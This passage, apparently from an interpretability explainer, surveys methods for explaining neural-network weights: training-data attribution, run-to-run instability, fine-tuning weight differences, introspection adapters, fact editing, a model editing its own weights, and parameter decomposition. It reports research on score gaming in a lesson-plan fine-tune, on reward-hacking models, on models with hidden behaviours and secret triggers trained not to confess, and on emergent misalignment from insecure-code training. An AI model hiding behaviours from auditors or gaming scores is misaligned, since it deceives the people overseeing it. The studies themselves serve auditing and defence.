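A fifth of the passes therefore gives about half of the score. A second method, MAGE, used 100 passes to reconstruct the table of influences on the image classifier with a relative error of only 0.16, but scored just 0.34. The error mainly reflects test images with large influences, whereas the score counts all test images equally.

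### From an output to one weight

All of these tests concern outputs. A training example's effect on a test loss is a sum over all the weights, where each term is the example's effect on one weight times the loss's sensitivity to that weight. A correct sum does not show that any particular term is large or interesting.

In principle, MAGIC can trace a single weight such as w1, because it can work backwards from any number that depends smoothly on the final weights. One backward pass would estimate how much each training image raised or lowered the final value of w1. If this took as long as attributing a test loss, tracing one weight of a small image classifier would take about 15 minutes.

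Chen and colleagues define the table needed to trace every weight, with a row for each weight and a column for each training example. For their image classifier, with 10 million weights and 50,000 training images, the table has 500 billion entries. Filling it row by row, at 15 minutes per row, would take about 285 years on one processor, but working forwards would need only 50,000 passes, one per image.

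Influence functions take less compute than unrolled differentiation but are less suitable for single weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, if training settles in a minimum and certain other conditions hold, the two methods approach the same answer except for a component along flat directions, which depends on the history of the run and may never settle. In their test on predicting the strength of concrete, this component hardly mattered because the outputs barely responded to movement in those directions. Such movement still changes individual weights, so an influence function can be accurate for every output even when it is wrong about a weight.

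The correct row for w1 would be a list of 50,000 mostly small effects, each valid only for one set of starting weights, one order of examples and modest changes to the data. This list would answer the history question, but it would be useful only if it had some pattern that people could describe.

### Tracing attention heads

Such patterns have appeared for whole attention heads. Induction heads, the copying heads described earlier, form abruptly. In the first models studied, they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Removing such a head from a finished model does not show what caused the ability to develop, according to the same survey.

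Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced these heads to their training data in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They adapted influence functions to a single head by using only that head's weights and replacing the test loss with a measure of how well the head works. They then ranked all the training samples from the period when the heads form by influence. The top 10 percent accounted for up to half of the total. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and the meaningless letters "Aczg" repeated, which makes sense for a head that copies repeated sequences.

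Unlike the 2023 experiment, this one included retraining. Blocking the updates from at most 10 percent of the samples, chosen by influence, made the induction heads form later, and repeating those samples made them form earlier. Removing or repeating random samples did neither. Samples that the method selected for one induction head also affected the others, so the explanation applies to a type of head more than to a particular one.

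However, the heads eventually reached similar strength in all of these runs. The influential samples were spread evenly over the period, and the heads continued to develop even when the researchers blocked 95 percent of the samples, so the abrupt change did not come from a special batch that arrived at the right moment. As with the redundant weights described earlier, other samples have the same effect when one is missing. The influential samples better explain when the heads appeared than why the model has them.

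The method also leaves out indirect effects. It calculates only how a text affects the induction head's own weights, but a text can also help the induction head by first training the head that supplies its marks. Since tracing a whole head already requires leaving these effects out, tracing one of its weights will be no easier.

### A change of one bit

So far, the starting weights and the order of the examples have stayed fixed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured what happens when they vary. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice under identical conditions, except that they changed one starting weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest step its number format allows. Such a change is typically about 0.0000000005.

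After one pass through the training data, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42. By the end, both networks were about 90 percent accurate, but they were no longer the same network. Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with 100 runs for each source of variation:

| What varied between runs | Spread of accuracy (standard deviation) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
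|---|---|---|
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |
| All the starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| All sources of randomness together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

Changing one bit had almost the same effect as replacing all the starting weights. The same was true of a small language model, where pairs of networks disagreed on about 17 to 18 percent of predictions in both cases. On handwritten digits, changing one bit had a smaller effect, with disagreement on 0.30 percent of images compared with 0.56 percent for the other sources.

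A one-bit change can grow large through small increases at each step. Three passes through the training data take about 290 steps at the batch size used, and a difference that grows by 6.5 percent per step becomes about a hundred million times larger in that time. In linear models, however, the one-bit change stayed vanishingly small throughout training and altered no predictions. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

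In the two-weight network, a tiny difference in starting values can determine which way a weight moves. If the input and target are both 1 and both weights start at one millionth, training with small steps raises both weights to 1. If they start at minus one millionth instead, both fall to −1. The product of the weights is 1 in either case, so the two trained networks compute the same function even though w1 moved in opposite directions. In the larger networks of Summers and Dinneen, the functions differed as well.

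Training remains sensitive to small changes after the first steps. When Summers and Dinneen trained the networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before introducing randomness, the final networks varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start. The variation shrank only gradually as they introduced the randomness later.

The last digit of an unrelated starting weight can be a cause of a weight's final value under the but-for test. It is a poor explanation, because the connection would probably not hold if almost anything else about the run changed. The same problem applies to training examples. Leaving one out changes at least one update, which can be enough to change the course of the whole run, whatever the example contained.

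MAGIC can make near-perfect predictions despite this because it is used with training procedures that respond smoothly to changes in the data, which many standard procedures do not. If removing 1 percent of the data changed the course of training unpredictably, no straight-line estimate could work. Engstrom and colleagues found that differentiating through standard training often gave infinite or useless values, so they modified the procedures. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps. MAGIC therefore shows that training can be made traceable, but its scores do not carry over to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

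### Attributing changes in the distribution over runs

To deal with this instability, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. The distribution depends on the training data, so they ask how removing an example would change the whole distribution rather than a single model.

Some attribution methods appear to fail because random differences between training runs easily hide small effects. For example, researchers found that influence functions poorly predict the result of retraining without a single example. Suppose that leaving out one image lowers the accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's classifier by an average of 0.01 percentage points, or one correct answer in 10,000. With a standard deviation of 0.26 points between runs, it would take about 5,400 runs with the image and 5,400 without it to make the difference twice its standard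 error. A method may predict this average effect correctly even if it fails to predict the difference between any single pair of runs.

A training example can also affect how much predictions vary between training runs without changing their average much. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more. On handwritten digits, they identified training images whose removal would reduce the variation, and confirmed this by retraining without them.

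Averaging over many runs is a sensible way to handle instability when studying outputs, but for a single weight it removes much of what we wanted to explain. The neurons of a hidden layer are interchangeable, so the weights from one input to them all have the same distribution over many runs. An example therefore has the same average effect on the first of these weights as on the three-hundredth, even if one belongs to a "war" neuron in a particular run and the other does not.

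The average can even hide an effect that occurs in every run. If both weights of the two-weight network start at the same value, either plus or minus one millionth with equal probability, they end at 1 or −1 with a target of 1, and at 2 or −2 with a target of 4. The average of w1 is zero for both targets, although changing the target from 1 to 4 doubles the size of w1 and raises the product of the two weights from 1 to 4 in every run.

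## Explaining all the changes from fine-tuning together

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it offers the best conditions for explaining weight changes. Developers have the weights from before and after, and they usually know what they wanted to teach the model. All fine-tuned versions of the same published model also start with the same neurons in the same order, so neuron 17 in one version normally corresponds to neuron 17 in another.

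The weight difference is all the weight changes between two versions of a model. Undoing one weight's change leaves open how the other weights would have changed instead. Undoing the whole weight difference avoids this problem because it restores the original model, so the weight difference passes the but-for test for everything the new model does differently. But this is true of every fine-tuned model, so it explains little until someone can say what a particular weight difference contains.

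### Nine changed numbers, one pattern

Suppose fine-tuning changes the nine weights of a 3 × 3 matrix by these amounts, in thousandths:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 | From input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| To output 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| To output 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Each row is a multiple of (3, 1, 2), and the multipliers are 2, 1 and −1. Together, the nine changes therefore add the pattern (2, 1, −1) to the output, scaled by how strongly the input matches the pattern (3, 1, 2). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such pairs of input and output patterns needed to build it, so this weight difference has rank one.

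For the input (1, 1, −2), the match is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the fine-tuned matrix gives the same output as before even though all nine weights have changed. The change of 6 in the top left corner makes sense only as part of the pattern, because undoing it alone would shift output 1 by 2 − 8 = −6 thousandths for this input.

A low-rank update, such as one produced by LoRA, consists of only a few of these patterns per matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-one update can change all 16.8 million weights, yet 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it. An update with two or more patterns can be described in more than one way, because different sets of patterns can add up to the same total. Singular value decomposition picks one set by requiring the patterns to be at right angles to each other.

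*WaXup* (2026) cites earlier findings that whole weight differences carry information about the task a model was trained on, and that combining several of them can give a model some ability at each task. Combining them would not work if they interacted very strongly.

### The largest changes and the most useful ones

One way to study a weight difference is to see where it is largest. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this in the attention layers of language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In a model with 13 billion weights, the size of the change roughly doubled from the early layers to the last one, which might suggest that the last layers learned the most.

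But when they trained only a fifth of the layers at a time, training the middle of the network worked best. A model with 7 billion weights solved 37.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after they trained one of the inner fifths, compared with 28 percent after they trained all the layers. In a smaller model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all the layers. They also swapped layers between the original and fine-tuned models, a more direct test of what the changes did, but the result was inconclusive because accuracy on a general knowledge test moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points in the example they give.

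*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a much larger set of experiments, in which 1,070 models were trained from 12 base models. Layers closer to the output changed more, but a model's improvement was most closely related to the size of the change about 60 percent of the way through the network. This is only a correlation, so the middle layers might have changed most in models that improved for some other reason. Still, both studies suggest that the size of a change is as poor a guide for layers as it is for single weights.

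The location of the changes also depends on what the model has to learn from the training data. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to write better lesson plans, as measured by a score they had designed. The score averaged separate ratings of a plan's five activities, so a plan could get the top score by repeating the highest-scoring choices five times. The fine-tuned models repeated those choices in every case, including 200 they had not seen in training. On the 30 weakest plans, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, while the average rating from trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5.

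LoRA updates of rank 1, 4, 8 and 16 were tested, and even rank 1 was enough for the complete collapse into repetition. Rank 1 means one pattern per matrix, though, and the updates covered seven kinds of matrix in each of 64 blocks of layers, plus the output projection, which turns the final activations into scores for the next token. Even the smallest update therefore had about 450 patterns.

The output projection held 75 to 93 percent of the update, measured by the sum of squared changes. The fine-tuned model had also memorised its training phrases, and 748 of the 750 descriptions it wrote for the 30 plans were exact copies of them. When the training examples kept more variety, the output projection's share was lower, at 66 to 80 percent for most of the models and 41 percent for one.

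Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that the training changed the model's output stage and left its reasoning mostly alone. This is plausible, but the output projection's large share of the squared changes doesn't prove it. A stronger test would apply only the output projection's part of the update and see whether the repetition still appears. They also trained each version only once, so the differences between ranks may be due to chance. The repetition is best explained without reference to weights, by the fact that it raised the score and appeared in every training example built to maximise the score.

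### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning sometimes has effects that its purpose does not predict. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave far outside that area. The best-known example is training on insecure code. Researchers later produced the effect with rank-one updates, which let them study the change as a single pattern.

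Fine-tuning may work by strengthening something the original model already contained, such as a general tendency to play a bad character. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models. After LoRA training on insecure code, the weight changes aligned with the direction for this character 3.7 times as much as expected by chance.

However, the match weakened as the rank of the update increased, and when the researchers trained all the weights without a limit on rank, the changes pointed the opposite way along this direction. The direction of the weight changes therefore depended on the training method as well as the data. A rank-one update is easy to study, but the explanation it suggests may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

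### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

If a weight difference is too complicated for people to read, perhaps a language model can describe it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method for this called Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each on data that teach a known lesson.
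2. Train a single additional LoRA update, called an adapter. When added to any of these copies, it should make the copy answer a question about its own lesson correctly.
3. Add the same adapter to a new copy and ask the question again.

They tested it in two settings. In the first, each copy had learned to bring up a hidden topic, such as American basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers made 4,760 such copies, all with rank-one updates, and kept 100 for testing. The question was "What topic were you trained on?"

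In the other setting, each copy had learned from 100 invented news stories about the same event and had to produce the headline the stories were based on, which did not appear in them. The researchers made 8,860 of these copies and again kept 100 for testing.

A language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
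|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter did very well in its own setting. The hidden topics were hard to find by other means. When each copy answered 20 ordinary questions without the secret code and another model guessed the topic from the answers, the average score was only 1.38. The topic adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the secret code and when the updates had higher rank, but it did less well on Qwen3-4B models in which fine-tuning could change every weight.

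But the adapters were almost useless in each other's settings. Each had learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of weight difference, and each test question revealed what kind of answer to look for.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret three-digit codes that triggered the behaviour, but these got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger is harder than reporting a topic because the model has to work backwards from a detector to the input that activates it, whereas to report a topic it only has to show some of the hidden behaviour.

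This failure affects whether the descriptions count as explanations. "This model talks about basketball" correctly states an effect of the weight difference, which anyone with the original model can confirm by comparing the two. But it omits the code that switches the behaviour on, so a reader can't even tell which messages would have produced an ordinary reply. It also doesn't identify which weights detect the code and which bring up the topic.

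### Does the description come from the weights?

It is also unclear whether the adapters use weight differences at all. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activations these produce. The adapter runs as part of the fine-tuned model and never receives a list of the changed weights, so the model's behavior might be enough to reveal the answer.

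*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, provides some evidence on this. It extended the method to a model with 70 billion weights and a wider range of behaviours, and tested it on 56 models that had hidden bad behaviours and had been trained not to confess them. The adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of these models. An AI agent investigating the models succeeded 59 percent of the time with the adapter and 53 percent with the next best tool.

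In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was already present in the model from which all the training copies were made, so there was no weight difference from that model for the adapter to read. The adapter had also never been trained to report the behaviour. For the two behaviours tested, it still reported the right one in 8 and 10 percent of its answers, compared with none without the adapter. When later fine-tuning introduced the same behaviours, the figures were 22 and 26 percent. The adapter can therefore report a behaviour without a weight difference, but it does so more often when there is one.

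Shenoy and colleagues think that the adapter mostly brings out information the model already contains about itself. In a smaller model, a rank-one adapter in a single layer reached 69 percent of the full adapter's performance. This fits their view, since such a small adapter could hardly hold a general method for decoding weights.

The adapters also tend to falsely report behaviours from their own training when the fine-tuned model has none of them. On a model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic scoring system, the adapter found 16 of 52 separate habits but never mentioned the aim that connected them, getting high scores.

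Yoshida and colleagues looked more directly at where the answers come from. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website, most of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety, and trained adapters to report whether each had become safer or riskier. They then replaced activations to see which ones determined the verdict. It depended mainly on the output of the original weights in the late layers, and less on what fine-tuning had added. A redesigned adapter, which received the fine-tuning's contribution as a separate input, relied on that contribution more and gave better answers. An adapter can evidently judge a weight difference correctly even when its verdict depends mostly on other parts of the network.

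The strictest test so far is *Imprint Reader* by Chen, Lin and Shao (2026). They trained a single model, the Reader, to describe updates temporarily added to its own weights. They used only updates that had demonstrably taught the original model a new fact or habit. The prompts gave no hint about the update's subject. Some training examples contained either no update or random noise, and for these the correct answer was that there was nothing to report.

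Even with 100 attempts per new update, the Reader produced a correct description for only 2 percent of the facts and 16 percent of the habits. The updates did carry some usable information, since each token of the correct description was about 13 percent more probable with the matching update than with an update for a different item.

Chen and colleagues found the Reader more useful when they did not have it generate a description. They calculated how its weights would have to change to make a desired description more likely, then used this to choose which weights to delete from the original model. Deleting 0.5 percent of the rows raised the rate at which the model refused harmful requests from 57.9 to 64.1 percent. When they aimed to reduce refusals instead, the rate fell to 55.4 percent. These effects are modest, but they show that one can steer a model using information that neither people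 nor the Reader can describe.

### Where a fact is stored and where one can change it

Editing seems like a good test of an explanation, because if we know which weights store a fact, we should be able to change the fact by changing those weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that a language model with 6 billion weights had learned.

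The researchers used causal tracing to find where a fact was stored. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 92 percent. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to almost nothing. The researchers then run the model again with the noise, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carried the information.

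They then edited each fact in different layers with ROME, which applies a rank-one update to one matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where tracing located the fact.

There was practically no such relationship. In layer 6, the usual place for these edits, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. This may be partly because the average editing score was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success.

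They also made the editing task more like tracing by requiring the edit to restore the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing results were then somewhat related to editing success, but always editing the same early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

The two-weight network shows why these results are compatible with tracing being accurate. If both weights and the input are 1, changing either weight alone to 1.5 raises the output to 1.5. Both edits succeed, but we can't learn from either where the old output was "stored". In a large network, too, a later layer can overwrite an earlier layer's contribution. Successful editing shows that a set of weights can control a behaviour, but many other sets may be able to control it as well.

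In their studies of layers, Zhao and Harada have since found a similar mismatch for whole fine-tuning runs, where the largest changes were not in the layers that seemed to matter most. A model that chose its own edits provides another example.

### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) that a language model from the Qwen3.5 family, with 27 billion weights, had improved itself without gradient descent. The model could write short programs to read and overwrite its weights. It could also inspect its activations and answer practice problems with and without an edit. The software blocked any calculation of slopes.

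The model's main weakness on these mathematics problems was that it often failed to stop. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. With a short limit, 80 percent of its answers were unfinished, but 96 percent of the finished ones were correct.

In one session, the model compared its activations for finished and unfinished answers. The difference was largest in the late layers, so it tried to remove that direction there, and its tests showed that this made things worse. It then moved to layer 8, where the difference was smaller, and weakened the direction by 5 percent in two matrices:

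new W = W − 0.05 × u × uᵀ × W

Here W is a weight matrix and u is the direction. The change to each matrix has rank one. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. As with the facts, editing worked best somewhere other than where the relevant information was easiest to see.

The best edit, from a later series of eight sessions, was even simpler. It added 0.5 to one type of bias (a constant that a layer adds to a sum) in every linear-attention layer, a kind of layer that keeps a running summary of the text so far. Accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points, and fewer answers ran out of space. In five of the eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit after a final test on reserved problems. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made one that severely damaged their performance. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5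 percent to zero.

These edits meet the standard of explanation by intervention in a limited way. Someone who knows about the bias can make the model stop sooner and can predict that removing the edit will undo the effect. But raising a class of biases by the same amount doesn't explain why training gave any of them its previous value or what each one does.

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a task with a known answer. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. It found that the largest weight in one output matrix in layer 30 was 1,397 times the typical size, compared with at most about 162 times in the other output matrices it examined. It then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others.

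The researchers tested the parts of this repair separately:

| Version of the damaged copy | Accuracy on 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| No repair | 0% |
| The model's full repair, 20 matrices | 33.0% |
| Only the repair to the damaged matrix | 55.0% |
| For comparison: the undamaged model | 58.5% |

The model had correctly identified the damaged matrix, but it had also wrongly diagnosed corruption in nearly all the layers. Its changes to the other 19 matrices lowered the score by 22 percentage points. Anyone who looked only at the rise from 0 to 33 percent would have counted this mistaken diagnosis as a success.

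The repair did not recover the lost weights either. The new values in the damaged rows were uncorrelated with the original ones, yet most of the accuracy came back. The repair therefore required only the information that those weights were far too large, not their original values. Such a fault is also much easier to find than the effects of normal training, which rarely makes a single weight stand out, although super weights are an exception.

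A better test of understanding would be predicting what an edit will do before trying it, including what it will leave unchanged. Researchers have attempted this with hand edits based on parameter components, which are patterns that add up to a network's weights. The 27-billion-weight model, by contrast, worked mostly by trial and error. In the session that led to the layer 8 edit, it used eight of its 20 test runs before concluding that every edit so far had made things worse.

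## Explaining weights through larger components

Predicting what an edit will do requires knowing which weights work together and on which inputs. A list of single weights does not contain this information, but the weights might divide naturally into larger parts. Parameter decomposition is a method of searching for such parts. It expresses a network's weights as a sum of parameter components, each a pattern across many weights. The goal is for each component to do one thing.

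### Splitting a matrix

Take the two-item memory described earlier and add a second output, which makes it a layer with four weights. Suppose French text now produces the activity (1, 1) at its inputs, and computer code produces (1, −1). The four weights are in the last column of this table:

| Connection | French component | Code component | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
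| Input 2 to output 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |

French text gives the output (4, 2) and code gives (2, 6). Every weight contributes to both outputs but, as in the memory, deleting the whole code component doesn't change the output for French, and deleting the whole French component doesn't change the output for code.

Each component has rank one, like the simplest fine-tuning updates. It consists of an input pattern v, which it reads, and an output pattern u, which it writes. The matrix W is the sum

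W = u₁ × v₁ᵀ + u₂ × v₂ᵀ + …

The French component reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 1). The code component reads (1, −1) and writes (1, 3). On French text the code component's match is 1 − 1 = 0, so it writes nothing.

The weights alone do not determine this split. We could instead use one component per input, with 3 and 4 in the first and 1 and −2 in the second. These components also have rank one and add up to the same matrix, but French text and code would each need both of them instead of one. If the layer's usual inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input would need only one of these components but both of the original ones. Singular value decomposition would find neither split, because it requires the output patterns to be at right angles. A decomposition into meaningful parts therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights, and should need few components on any one input.

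### Why the rest must be removable in any combination

Checking the output after removing all the supposedly unneeded components together is too weak a test of whether a component is needed. Suppose someone splits a network's single weight of 2 into three components that add up to 2: 2 for the first training example, 2 for the second, and −2 that is never needed. This split is meaningless, but it passes the test because keeping only an example's own component gives the right output on that example.

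Removing only some of the unneeded components exposes the trick. If we run the first example and leave the second example's component in place, the weight becomes 4 and the output doubles. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe the same trick for a whole network, with one invented component per training example. Such a set would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. They therefore require the output to stay the same no matter which unneeded components one removes, or how much of each.

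This is useful because explanations of single outputs can then add up to an explanation of the network. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, the two sets together should still explain both outputs.

### From attribution to adversarial removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description of the network's behaviour, averaged over the training examples. This version used attribution to estimate which components an input used, without removing them. Each component contained a value for every weight in the network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory of the model.

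Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, made the components much smaller by confining each to one matrix and to rank one. In a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, each component takes 3,840 numbers to describe instead of 2.4 million. These are technically subcomponents, which can be combined across matrices into full components, but most could be interpreted without combining them. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

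This version also replaced attribution with actual removal. A second network learns to predict each component's causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1, at every position in a text. Training then multiplies each component by a factor

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays in full. A component with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and the network's output should not change.

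But random removals rarely come close to the worst case. Suppose 100 unneeded components each shift the same output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Removing a random portion of each typically changes the output by about 0.3, because the shifts mostly cancel. Removing only the 50 that shift it down raises it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for such cases, which gave adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) its name. An optimiser adjusts the removals to do as much damage as possible, and training adjusts the components and their importances to limit the damage. A further penalty on components that are important very often makes the method more likely to split a rank-one pattern that combines two unrelated jobs.

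The search can also be too strict. In the example with 100 components, the shifts might be harmless noise that a decomposition could reasonably ignore. When testing a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same removals for every text in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that recur across texts.

### A language model in 10,000 components

One application of VPD decomposed 24 matrices, with about 28 million weights in total, from a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. It left out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 components available, the method used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, were important for a given token.

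The decomposition reduces how much one has to look at for any single prediction, but it is not a shorter way to write down the weights. Ten thousand components take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they are in, roughly as many as the 28 million weights.

How much of the model's ability this part preserves depends on what happens to the other components:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
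|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant components removed completely | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the important components, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. The gap in loss is small, but late in training a small improvement takes a lot of computation. The 205 components per token therefore account for the more basic part of what the model learned and leave out much of the later refinement.

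The worst-case test went less well. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the originals by KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. So removing some combinations of "unimportant" components wrecks the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reason above, but they think much more is achievable. They do not know how much is enough for explanations to add up.

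Based on the reported dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, so the method takes a lot of compute. Nobody has decomposed this larger network, but that matters less than it might seem, since one can check any of its predictions by removing the components.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is to replace parts of the network with something easier to read. A transcoder is a wider substitute for a layer of neurons, trained to compute the layer's output from its input with only a few units active at a time. It can be readable and accurate, but it is a different function with different weights, so it doesn't directly explain the original weights.

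Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four neuron layers of their model with either a VPD or a transcoder description. For the same number of active parts, counted in any of three ways, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did. The comparison gives VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on one layer's output at a time.

VPD's advantage disappeared when transcoders were also trained on the final output and tested under their training conditions. One type, trained on unaltered activations, raised the loss by only 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. The transcoders had apparently learned to fit the particular arrangement they were trained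 in, as well as what each layer computes.

The two methods also respond differently to extra capacity. Larger transcoders tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features in use grows with the number available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This is some evidence that the count reflects the network and not just the capacity they chose.

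An intruder test measured how readable the components were. In this test, a language model sees several texts on which a component is important and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. Once importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD components did about as well as ordinary transcoder features.

### Attention spread over several heads

Components can be larger than the units people usually study. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with keys computed from tokens up to that point, and takes information mainly from tokens whose keys match the query. Many language models have a "previous token head" that mostly attends to the preceding token. In the second layer of this model, one of the six heads does this, but most of the others also attend to recent tokens.

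VPD traced this behaviour to one query component and one key component. Each spans several heads, so studying only the best-known head would have revealed only part of the mechanism. Both components are important on more than 96 percent of tokens. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query component made no visible difference.

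The same query component works with a second key component, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, over a different range in each head. A third pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". This pair is mostly in one head, and it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A weight in the query matrix can therefore contribute to several of these behaviours. Its value is the sum of one term from each of the matrix's 512 components and a small remainder.

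### How the model chooses "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 59 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components behind this prediction in two ways. Simply keeping as few components as possible gave a neat circuit of six, in two paths:

- Four components carry something like "female" from "princess" to the position of "lost", the last of them through an attention layer.
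- Two components detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

The circuit seems to work very well. With only its six components switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 90 percent, and the model also produces "her" after "The lady lost". Removing the last component of the first path from the intact model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

However, 90 percent is well above the original 59 percent, which suggests that something is missing. When an optimiser selected which of the other components to leave on, it pushed the probability of "her" below 0.05 percent. The six components can produce the word but cannot suppress the computations that favour other words.

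When the circuit had to survive such interference, it had 150 components, and the probability could still fall to 44 percent. The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 components, 95 of them the same. The six-component circuit found for the prince produced "his" when given the princess sentence, so the male pronoun may be the model's default.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are like the six-component circuit, because few searches include a worst-case test. This could partly explain why two working circuits for the same task can have so little in common. Good explanations may also have to be longer than hoped. The longer circuit involves 150 components for one word in a tiny model, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it. They estimated the connections between components from slopes, which show how strongly one component influences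 another on that sentence but not what function connects them.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a component is a working part, we should be able to change what it does without affecting anything else. In the small matrix above, suppose we want the output for code to be (0, 10) instead of (2, 6). We keep the code component's input pattern and change its output pattern from (1, 3) to (0, 5). This changes all four weights, from 3, 1, 4 and −2 to 2, 2, 6 and −4, but the output for French is still (4, 2).

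Bushnaq and colleagues did the same in the language model. They found six components in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its output pattern with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o":

new W = W − (u + α × d) × vᵀ

d is the direction for "o", with length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula has a minus sign because this component's match with its input is negative on emoticons, so the two minus signs cancel. The edited model completed emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o", without further training. Goodfire lists the other five components with labels such as "predicts emoticons and smiley faces". The edit left them in place, so it presumably worked by outweighing them.

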